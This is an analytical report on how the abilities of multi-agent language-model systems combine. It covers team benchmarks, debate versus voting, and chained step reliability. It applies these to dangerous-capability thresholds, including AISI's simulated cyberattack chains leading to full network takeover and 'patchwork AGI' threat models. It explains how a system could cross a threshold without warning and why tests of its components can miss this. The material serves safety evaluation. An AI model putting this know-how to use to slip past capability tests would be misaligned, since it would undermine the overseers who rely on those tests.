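In the regression, the trace-level measure had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66), but its interaction with the single-agent baseline was significant (p = 0.022). Even that result is hard to interpret because each coordination measure has only one value per architecture, and five architectures are too few to separate the effects of error amplification, message density, duplicated work, efficiency, overhead and the number of agents.

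### Which errors teams make

Kim and colleagues build on a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. These fall into three groups: poor task or role specification, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. Each group affects the combination rules differently. A bad specification can make every agent fail at once, which removes the benefit of backups. Misalignment acts like an extra step in a chain. A verification failure stops a team from using a correct answer that one of its members found.

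For their own analysis, Kim and colleagues counted four types of error.

| Error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failure of coordination | Not applicable | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

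Independent teams made about as many errors as the baseline, as expected, since their agents don't check each other's work. Decentralised and centralised teams made fewer errors of the first three types and had few coordination failures. Hybrid teams, whose communication is more complicated, did worse. Their rate of accumulated numerical error was 26.4%, which is above the baseline, and their coordination failure rate was 12.4%.

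Yet centralised teams succeeded no more often than single agents on average. One explanation is that they made fewer mistakes but more often ran out of budget or turns before finishing. That would fit the crafting example, where the problem was wasted effort and no agent misunderstood another.

### The rules beside the scores

Kim and colleagues didn't test any of the four combination rules, but their scores can be roughly compared with them. Most of their teams are copies of one model, and the single-agent baseline gives that model's success rate on the whole task. The last row of this table is an inference from the scores, not a finding of the study.

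| | Separable task (Finance Agent) | Sequential task (PlanCraft) | Tool-heavy task (WorkBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, measured | 35% | 57% | 63% |
| Strongest-member rule | 35% | 57% | 63% |
| Coverage rule, three independent attempts | 72% | 92% | 95% |
| Weakest-link rule | Needs scores for each piece | Needs scores for each piece | Needs scores for each piece |
| Chained reliability | Needs scores for each piece | Needs scores for each piece | Needs scores for each piece |
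| Teams, measured | 55–63% | 17–35% | 56–66% |
| Best fit (inference) | Coverage, with some loss | Chained reliability, with extra steps | Strongest member |

On Finance Agent, every kind of team scored well above what the strongest-member rule predicts, so that rule fails here. The coverage rule allows for the gain, but it isn't clear what the agents were pooling. Independent teams, whose members never communicate, already scored about 55%, so roughly 20 of the 28 points that centralised teams gained don't require coordination. The benchmark scores answers against experts' checklists, so three answers joined together may simply cover more of a checklist than one.

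PlanCraft teams fell far below both whole-task predictions. A chain can explain this if dividing the work adds steps that can fail. For example, two handoffs that each succeed 70% of the time would lower a 57% success rate to 28%, which is what centralised teams scored. But the 70% rate was chosen to match that result, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

If a team succeeded only when all three of its independent agents completed the whole PlanCraft task, its predicted success rate would be 0.568³, or 18%. Independent teams scored 17%, but this close match is probably a coincidence, because the same formula predicts 3% on BrowseComp-Plus, where independent teams scored about 21%.

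Multi-agent scores on WorkBench fall both above and below the single agent's 63%. The strongest-member rule is a good approximation here, though it can't explain why debate did slightly better. Kim and colleagues argue that coordination hurts more on tasks with many tools, because each agent has less budget left for using them. That effect isn't statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.205), and WorkBench is their only benchmark with 16 tools.

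### What a message leaves out

A handoff can help as well as hurt, since a short message also spares the next agent a long and distracting record. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express this as a trade-off. If agent $i$ has a record $M_i$ and passes on a message $m_i$, dividing the work helps when

$$H(M_i \mid m_i) > \beta\,\Delta_i(m_i)$$

The left side is the amount of information the message leaves out, and $\Delta_i$ is the part of this that the next agent needed. The weight $\beta$ is larger for more capable models, which lose less from a long record and can make more use of its details.

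To test this, they compared a team with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept the full record. They grouped the benchmarks by how much a message had to contain. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one agent finds an object and another uses it, so the message needs little more than the object's location. In WorkBench, later actions depend on exact details such as email addresses and times. The table gives the team's gain or loss in percentage points.

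| Benchmark | What the message must carry | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Little | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch | Little | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | Little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop | More | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | More | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench | Many exact details | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

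The pattern matches the theory well. Teams gained on every benchmark where a short message is enough. On the three benchmarks where messages need to contain more, the strongest model's score fell, though by only 0.3 points on WebShop. When Yu and colleagues removed the object's location and state from the ALFWorld message, success fell by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest.

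These results call for caution because Yu and colleagues assigned benchmarks to groups by judgement and didn't measure $\beta$ separately from the results it is supposed to explain. The single agent in this comparison also had to follow the team's plan, which often makes a single agent worse. When Qwen3.5-27B worked alone in its own way on ALFWorld, it succeeded 90.3% of the time, slightly above the team's 89.5%. With the weakest model, the team still beat a single agent working in its own way (54.5% to 36.6%). All three models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the shrinking gain as models improve matters more than the size of any gain in the table.

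### A chain that includes handoffs

Theorems about whether dividing work among agents helps reach conflicting conclusions. Some show that a single agent with the same information and computing budget can't do worse than a team, because passing on a summary can only lose information. Others show that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to the theorems' assumptions. The first kind assumes that a single agent uses a long record perfectly, while the second allows the team several attempts at every step without counting them against its computing budget.

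Their own model extends chained reliability in two ways. The chance of failure at each step rises with the length of the record, and every handoff adds a further chance of failure. To illustrate it, they imagine an agent checking a ledger, one transaction per step. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps. An agent that carries on alone fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handoff loses about 2%. Those assumptions give these success rates for the whole ledger:

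| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

Handing over after every transaction helps only on ledgers of more than about 21 transactions, because the record on a shorter ledger never gets long enough to cause problems. Handing over every five transactions avoids most of the handoff losses and still keeps each record short.

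Anchan and Sen then tested the approach on a real ledger task with a language model. They measured how accuracy declined in single-agent runs and estimated the handoff loss from pairs of runs in which the agent either continued or handed over. From these measurements alone, they predicted that a team of five-step agents would start to beat a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. The team won at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100), and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

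This is much better evidence for a combination rule than a comparison of final scores, because the prediction used only measurements of the parts. But it covers only one task and one model. Anchan and Sen also didn't test ledgers short enough for the single agent to beat the team, so the formula could still be wrong about when to use a team.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

People also use teams to save time, and here the structure of the task sets a clear limit. If a fraction $p$ of the work can happen in parallel, Amdahl's law from computer engineering says that $s$ workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

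$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Five agents can therefore work up to 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% is. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of up to five agents, each with 20 small programming jobs. In one version 18 of the jobs were independent, and in another 16 depended on each other. The independent jobs benefited most from extra agents, though their speed-up was below the limit overall. On the dependent jobs, teams with fixed assignments used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens to finish 1.13 times as fast.

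Teams were also faster when the experimenters assigned the jobs in advance. The median team was then 1.36 times as fast as one agent, compared with 0.88 times when the agents chose their own jobs. The median number of failed tests also rose from 4 to 19 when the agents chose. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started jobs before the ones they depended on were ready. These losses come from how the agents interact, so tests of each agent alone wouldn't reveal them.

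Teams with fixed assignments had a different weakness, which was that everyone had to wait for the slowest agent in each round. This is the weakest-link rule applied to time. The slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than the average with fixed assignments, and 1.42 seconds longer when agents could pick up unfinished jobs. The rule that fits a team's speed can therefore differ from the rule that fits its correctness.

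### Debate against voting

Debate is supposed to help agents correct each other, but a debate among five agents also produces five initial answers, and a simple vote on those may be enough. Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the averages:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Vote on five initial answers | 74.7% |
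| Two-round debate among five agents | 71.5% |

A vote among the five initial answers scores almost 8 percentage points higher than one attempt. Debate starts from the same five answers and uses more computation, but its gain over one attempt is only 4.5 points. The extra attempts therefore account for the gain, and the discussion then reduces it by about 3 points.

A simple model shows how this can happen. In each round, suppose that a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right, the expected change in that share is

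$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

Debate therefore raises the average agent's accuracy when $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$ and lowers it when $p$ is above that threshold. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 50% improve to 55% after one round, and agents that start at 80% decline to 76%.

This would produce a saturation effect like the one Kim and colleagues report, but at a level that depends on how easily agents change their minds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model assumes that $a$ and $b$ don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unlikely in a real debate, where a majority is hard to resist. Choi and colleagues have a similar theoretical result. As Anchan and Sen summarise it, under certain conditions debate leaves an agent's expected belief where it was after the first round, so it has no general tendency to move agents towards the truth.

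Even a vote on five answers is too weak a baseline for a debate if both are meant to use the same amount of computation, because debating agents also have to read each other's messages. If a question is about as long as an answer, a two-round debate among five agents uses as many tokens as 20 separate attempts. Across the nine studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 percentage points below repeated sampling or budget-matched baselines. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt, it had no advantage over repeated attempts.

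Debate can help more when agents know different things. If all the agents have the same question and documents, discussion can't add information, although it may help them think. Agents that each have part of the evidence need to combine it, but debate doesn't guarantee that they'll succeed. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, agents with different clues debated a question with four possible answers and did worse than random guessing.

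### Equal budgets and newer models

Several other experiments gave teams and single agents roughly equal computing budgets. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent each tried to improve on a starting system with the same number of model calls. The team gained 11.2 percentage points and the single agent 9.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times the computing, the team only tied the single agent. The strongest-member rule fits this result as well as any other rule.

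Another comparison, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, suggests that results depend heavily on who divides the work. According to Anchan and Sen, repeated attempts by one model beat six automated multi-agent frameworks on almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on a task with a lot of context, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated frameworks failed.

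The clearest gain from teamwork comes from *AgentRadio* (2026), a system that aims to keep agents aware of each other's work during long tasks. Four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.1% and cost $19.45 per task. Taking the best of six separate runs by a single agent cost $17.76 and scored 37.9%, only 5.6 points above one run. Simply dividing the task among agents did about as well as the six runs for less than a third of the price, so most of the advantage seems to come from communication. The four agents also beat a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8, which scored 57.2%.

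If "best" means best by the benchmark's own scoring, six runs of this agent can score at most 37.9% under the coverage rule. The team scored 24 points more, so its members must have combined partial work into results that none of those runs achieved. The runs must also have failed mostly on the same tasks, because six independent runs with a 32% chance each would succeed at least once on 90% of tasks.

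There is little evidence yet on the latest models. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared single agents with teams at finding cheap plans for power systems. With GPT-6.1 Sol, their plans cost the same for five systems, and the teams' plans cost slightly more for the other three (New York, Mexico and South Africa). This fits the strongest-member rule but is a weak test of it, because a team can't improve on a single agent that has already found the cheapest plan available.

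## How each rule lets a system cross a capability threshold

If a regulator had set a threshold of 50% on AgentRadio's benchmark, the single agent's 38% in the best of six runs would have given no reason to expect the team's 62%. People say that a system crosses a threshold like this "without warning", but the phrase can mean any of three things:

- No component passes the threshold on its own.
- The system's own score barely rises before the crossing, so repeated tests of the whole system show failure after failure and then a pass.
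- The crossing comes from a new arrangement of unchanged parts, such as a better orchestrator or more attempts, so there is no new model to prompt a test.

In the AgentRadio case, the single agent would have failed and the model hadn't changed, but one measurement can't show whether the team's score had been rising. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relays a warning that specialised agents could gain a dangerous joint capability just by interacting, even if each one stays below the threshold and would pass a safety test alone.

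### Tests of the members

If the strongest-member rule holds, a system can't cross a threshold that none of its members can cross alone. Testing every member on the whole task is then enough, provided that each has the tools and compute it will have in the system. Rearranging a team that underuses its best member can raise the team's score, but not above that member's. The remaining risk is that the best member's score jumps from one model to the next.

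Under the coverage rule, a team can pass a threshold that none of its members comes near. Suppose nine agents each have a 30% chance of completing a dangerous task, they fail independently, and someone can recognise a success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, which passes a 95% threshold. That chance rises steadily as the team grows, from 30% with one agent to 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight, so anyone who tests the team at each size will see it approaching the threshold before it crosses.

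A threshold crossing is harder to see when the agents stay the same and the router improves. In the earlier pair, each agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, independently of the other. If their router goes from 60% to 80% accuracy on the tasks that only one of them can solve, the system goes from solving 65 tasks to 74 and crosses a threshold of 70.

### Skills that are dangerous only together

Agents that pool their skills can go from no chance at a task to a good chance in one step. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with rules of the form "a system that has all of these capabilities also gains those". A system can reach the capabilities it starts with, plus any it gains when the rules are applied repeatedly until they add nothing new.

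Spera's main example is a travel service with 12 capabilities. Understanding a request unlocks searches for flights, hotels and visa rules. Choosing the best price requires searches and the customer's profile, and bookings depend on that choice. On its own, an agent that starts with only the ability to understand requests reaches four capabilities, and one that starts with only customer profiles reaches one. Together they reach all 12, including the bookings.

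The safety proof needs only three capabilities. One agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and a rule combines the two into the forbidden capability $f$, so the pair can reach $f$ although neither agent can alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. The more useful contribution is a procedure that lists the capabilities a system could safely acquire and those one step beyond its present reach (the "near-miss frontier"). Finding a forbidden capability on that frontier gives a warning that testing each agent separately would not.

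The procedure can only find combinations that somebody has written down as rules, and nobody has a complete list for language models. It also treats a capability as present or absent, whereas agents usually succeed some of the time. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This shows that joint dependencies are common but not how often they lead to anything dangerous. (Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method.)

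If the gain from a capability is the number of capabilities it lets a system reach, a capability can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the travel example, understanding requests adds four capabilities to an empty system and 11 to one that already has customer profiles. Crossings of this kind are sudden because returns can increase in this way. Spera's claim that gains from new capabilities are submodular, which means that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, therefore looks doubtful.

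### Filling the last gap

Under the minimum rule, a system can improve in almost every respect without any change in its score. If a task needs five skills and the model is bad at one of them, improving the other four doesn't raise the score.

| Version | Four other skills | Missing skill | Minimum rule | O-ring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Second model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
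| Third model | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Third model with a new tool | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Most of the jump comes from progress in the other skills that the gap had hidden, although the tool gets the credit. Under the minimum rule, adding the same tool to the first model would have given a predicted score of only 0.60. The longer a gap lasts while other skills improve, the bigger the jump when something fills it. Under the O-ring rule, there is some warning, because improvements in the other skills raise the score a little while the gap remains.

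No component in this example can do the whole task, so each would score zero on a test of it. Tests of the separate skills are more informative, since under either rule the system can't do better than its worst necessary part. A system can score 95% only if every necessary part scores at least 95%. But testers also have to test the tool, which may not exist yet when they test the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a gap of this kind in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a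 newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Better IT skills may have let the model use an ability with industrial equipment that it already had, or it may have improved at both. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### A hundred steps

Suppose a dangerous task has 100 independent, equally hard steps, and the system has to get all of them right. The threshold is a 50% success rate on the whole task. The error rate per step halves from each row of the table to the next.

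| Error rate per step | Success on the whole task | Average number of steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.000003% | 5 |
| 8% | 0.02% | 11 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 24 |
| 2% | 13% | 43 |
| 1% | 37% | 63 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 78 |

The system reaches the threshold when each step succeeds $0.5^{1/100}$, or about 99.3%, of the time. A tester who runs the whole task 20 times at each stage will probably see no success in the first three rows, but after three more halvings of the error rate, the system is over the threshold. The tester would have had a much earlier warning from the average number of steps completed, shown in the last column, which more than doubled with each halving while the success rate on the whole task was still close to zero.

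The general relationship follows from differentiating $C = p^s$, where $C$ is the success rate on the whole task:

$$\frac{dC}{C} = s\,\frac{dp}{p}$$

A 1% relative gain in the success rate of each step therefore raises $C$ by about $s$%, as long as the gains are small. Over 100 steps, an improvement of 0.1% per step raises $C$ by 10.5%, close to the formula's 10%. An improvement of 1% raises it by 170%, because the gains compound. These are percentages of the system's current success rate, so the absolute gain is small when that rate is low. The 0.1% improvement adds less than 0.2 percentage points to a system with a 4% step error and nearly 4 points to one with a 1% step error.

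Longer chains cross a threshold more suddenly if the success rate per step rises by a fixed amount each year, but not if the error rate per step falls by a fixed percentage each year. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, a chain of $s$ steps has a success rate of approximately $e^{-s\varepsilon}$, which depends only on $s\varepsilon$, the expected number of errors. Doubling the number of steps therefore delays the crossing by the time the error rate takes to halve, but doesn't change its shape. Any long chain needs about four and a half halvings to go from 10% to 90% success. If the error rate halved every four months, in line with the recent doubling time of time horizons, that would take about 18 months, which is fast by a regulator's standards. The system in the table would go from 1.7% to 50% in about ten months.

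Rearranging a system's parts can be much faster than improving its model. In a voting scheme like MAKER's, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote can cut the error rate per step about a hundredfold, or more than six halvings, with the same model.

A 50% threshold may also be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, an attacker has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. By that standard, the system became dangerous around the third row.

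### A chain with 32 steps

AISI's other simulated network, "The Last Ones", is a chain of 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and its newer version finished in 6 of 10. A count of full takeovers alone would have been zero for every earlier model, although the best of them already completed half the steps on average.

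The average step count suggested that a full takeover was near, but not exactly when it would come. The chain formula gives a rough estimate of how often to expect one, assuming that all steps are equally hard and a run ends at its first error. An average of 16 steps then implies a 95.3% success rate per step and a full takeover in 22% of runs, while an average of 22 steps implies 97.6% per step and a full takeover in 46%. The actual figures were 0 and 3 out of 10 runs. With so few runs, the shortfall could be chance, but a few unusually hard steps late in the attack would also produce it.

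These scores also depend on how much computing each run gets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from an eighteen-month period and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of computing at run time, with no sign of levelling off by 100 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI tested. A user with a larger token budget might get a model past a threshold it failed to reach in AISI's tests.

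### Jumps that come from the metric

Researchers had this argument about single models before they had it about agent systems. They had reported "emergent abilities" that small language models seemed to lack and that appeared abruptly in larger ones, at sizes nobody had predicted. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

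Their explanation is a chain in which the steps are the tokens of an answer. In their model, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, a measure of model size:

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If the answer has $L$ tokens and only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is about $p(N)^L$. If the score is instead the number of corrections the answer needs, it is about $L(1 - p(N))$. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, raising $p(N)$ from 50% to 80% to 95% raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

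Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, and the jumps became smooth improvements. They also added more test questions, because a test with 100 questions can't measure a success rate of 0.1%. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two metrics that give no partial credit, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice answers, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

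Researchers have also created jumps on purpose. Their image classifiers improved smoothly on single images but appeared to acquire an ability suddenly when the score required every image in a set to be right.

A single step can also produce a jump in ability if it has a pass mark. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post that replies to Schaeffer and colleagues, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. If the heights the athlete reaches have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from 2% to 50% to 98% as the average height rises from 80 cm to 100 cm to 120 cm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an ability more generally as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a fixed value, and recommends looking for internal measures of progress that change before the visible jump.

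### Whether the smooth measure matters

But people often care about the abrupt measure. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. The hurdle post adds that reasoning tasks need many steps to succeed together, so the jump is real for the task as a whole. The same is true of a threshold for dangerous abilities if harm occurs only when the whole chain succeeds, however smoothly the steps improve. A system with a 98% chance of getting each of 100 independent steps right completes the chain 13% of the time, and raising that chance to 99.5% raises the completion rate to 61%.

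Harm doesn't always require complete success, though. An attacker who gets halfway through a network may already have stolen something valuable, and a person may be able to finish what an agent started. In such cases, the number of steps completed is a better measure than the rate of complete successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from the analysis, which leaves open whether models can have others. Later work supports that caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice tests. Performance rose sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This happened even with continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer.

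Part of the original survey may also have missed jumps. Besides using hand-labelled cases, Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-Bench results with a score that divides the full range of performance by the typical change between models. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100, although the rise from 20% to 90% is clearly a jump.

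Some jumps also happen inside the model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that training runs differing only in their random starting conditions could fall into two groups, one that did well on a task and one that did badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that an ability can appear abruptly when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. The models in that experiment had at most 410 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. If it does, the average over many training runs could look smooth even when the ability jumped in the one model a developer releases.

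### Forecasting a jump

A smooth measure gives a useful warning only if it predicts when the abrupt measure will change. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could, but researchers have since had partial success with such predictions.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models that performed at chance on a task would start to improve. They gave weak models extra training on the task, called finetuning, and found that improvement then began earlier in general training, and earlier still with more task data. They measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated to almost none, which let them estimate when a model without finetuning would start to improve. In some cases the prediction held for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

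The method was tested mainly on four benchmarks where the jump had already happened, so those tests weren't forecasts of unknown results. It also requires examples of the task to train on, which may be scarce or too risky to use if the task is dangerous.

Another method, PassUntil, measures very low success rates directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes it as a test with practically unlimited resolution that makes the chance of solving each problem predictable from small models. In the 100-step example, it would distinguish the 0.02% success rate in the second row from the 1.7% in the third. With only 20 attempts at each, both would probably show zero successes.

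*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and reports that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a predictable trend in one experimental setup may not hold in another.

All this work concerns single models. For an agent system, the natural smooth measure is the error rate per step, but it has to be measured precisely. If testers observe 1,000 steps and count 7 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The success rate on the 100-step task could then be between 23% and 75%, a range that includes the threshold. According to the hurdle post, people also may not know how to divide a task into predictable steps until something has solved it.

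### Two routes to patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues say a network of agents could become a patchwork AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when it gets a smarter orchestrator. The two routes depend on different combination rules, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely either one is.

The gradual route assumes the coverage rule, in the version where agents pool their skills. Each new skill widens the range of tasks the system can do, and progress may speed up, since an eleventh skill roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. The system could still cross the threshold abruptly, because a general intelligence can't lack any skill that people routinely use, which makes the last missing skill a weakest link. A network might fill that last gap by hiring someone, since Tomašev and colleagues also recognize a weaker sense of patchwork AGI, in which people supply narrow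 skills, such as physical work, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

The sudden route works only if the agents already have the skills and the network uses them badly. A new orchestrator can remove coordination losses that hide ability, but it can't supply a skill that every agent lacks. The router experiments showed plenty of unused ability, but better routers recovered little of it. Orchestrators helped much more on Finance Agent, though the same arrangement halved the score on PlanCraft.

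One new orchestrator therefore seems unlikely to bring a network to general ability, which requires gains across many fields at once. A sudden crossing on one dangerous task seems much more plausible, especially on a long task where an orchestrator adds a reliable check after each step. Adding these checks works through the chain rule and requires no new skills.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network with no central orchestrator, in which agents find each other and borrow or buy the skills they lack. This too relies on coverage, and its speed would depend on how quickly the cost of such deals fell. They warn that there may be no clear moment of arrival and suggest tracking the growth of collective ability alongside fixed thresholds. Tracking growth would help with the gradual route, but much less with a new orchestrator, because the earlier trend describes the system before that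 change.

The table shows which kinds of crossing without warning each rule allows.

| Rule | No component passes alone | Score barely rises beforehand | Same parts, new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | No, if testers try every member on the whole task | Only if the best member's own score jumps | No, because the best member sets the limit |
| Coverage | Yes | Yes for a task that needs one missing skill; no if the team just adds more independent attempts | Yes, with a better router or checker |
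| Weakest link (minimum) | Yes on the whole task; no on tests of every piece | Yes, until something fills the last gap | Yes, if an unused part can fill the gap |
| Weakest link (O-ring) | Yes on the whole task; no on tests of every piece | Partly, since stronger roles still raise the score a little | Yes, if agents swap into roles that suit them better |
| Chained reliability | Yes on the whole task; no if testers know every step's error rate | Yes for complete successes; no for step errors | Yes, with votes, checks or fewer handoffs |

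## What tests of the parts can and cannot show about the whole

Safety testers usually want to show that a system can't do something dangerous, but tests of its parts are better at showing what the system can do. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) proves a version of this asymmetry in coalition logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about. In this logic, a group can "ensure" a goal if its members have a joint action that achieves the goal whatever the other agents do.

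If one group of agents can ensure a goal, a second group can ensure another, and the groups have no members in common, then together they can ensure both, because each group can do what it would have done anyway. Inabilities don't combine in this way. In Wang's counterexample, two agents each choose action *a* or action *b*, and they reach the goal only if both choose *a*. Neither can ensure the goal alone, because the other might choose *b*, but together they can.

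The condition that the groups share no members matters. In another of Wang's examples, a single agent can reach one goal with one action and a second goal with another, but no action reaches both. So if an agent passes a separate test for each of two jobs, that doesn't show it can do both in one run. It might have enough computing budget for either job but not both.

If a whole group can't ensure a goal, it follows that no smaller group within it can. But no test can establish that a group is unable in this sense, because the theorem is about the best joint action available to the group, and a test shows only what the group did under one orchestrator. In the logic, adding a member never makes a group less able. Yet the PlanCraft teams scored far below a single agent, even though they could have let one agent do all the work.

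The logic also covers only a single round of choices and guaranteed outcomes. An agent that completes a dangerous task 99% of the time, and otherwise fails by chance, would count as unable to ensure success. Wang warns that harm can still happen when a system can't guarantee it. Expressing thresholds for success rates therefore requires a logic that includes probabilities.

### Bounds that hold for any correlation

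If testers know each component's success rate $p_i$ but not how the failures overlap, they can still put limits on the result:

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one succeeds}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

$$\max\Big(0,\, 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

For the running example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the limits are 0.9 to 1 for at least one success and 0.2 to 0.5 for all three. The failure rates of 10%, 20% and 50% add up to 80%, so at most 80% of jobs have a failure and all three succeed on at least 20%.

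| Components | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Three, at 90%, 80% and 50% | 90–100% | 20–50% |
| Nine at 30% | 30–100% | 0–30% |
| Ten at 99% | 99–100% | 90–99% |
| A hundred at 99% | 99–100% | 0–99% |
| A hundred at 99.9% | 99.9–100% | 90–99.9% |

For a chain, the lower limit on the chance of success is one minus the expected number of errors. With a hundred steps at 99.9% reliability, the limit is 90%. At 99%, one error is expected, so the limit is zero and therefore useless.

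The upper limits are more useful for safety because they can rule out some outcomes. If three agents each have a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt, and each makes one separate attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 30%, so they can't reach a 50% threshold this way. But with ten attempts each, the upper limit is 100%.

Testers can narrow the range by measuring how often each pair of components fails on the same job. Suppose the pairs in the three-component example fail together on 2%, 5% and 10% of jobs.

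| What testers know | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 90–100% | 20–50% |
| Success rates and joint failures of each pair | 98–100% | 35–37% |

Pairwise figures aren't always this informative. With three agents that each fail half the time, they still left coverage anywhere from 75% to 100%. But collecting them takes little work, because testers only have to run every component on the same jobs and keep the result for each job as well as the average.

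### What the bounds take for granted

The bounds allow for any correlation, but they assume that each component performs as well in the system as it did in the test. They also assume that the system succeeds exactly when "any" or "all" of the listed components do.

The financial-report team violates the second assumption because its members, like Wang's two agents, can reach the goal together but not in separate attempts.

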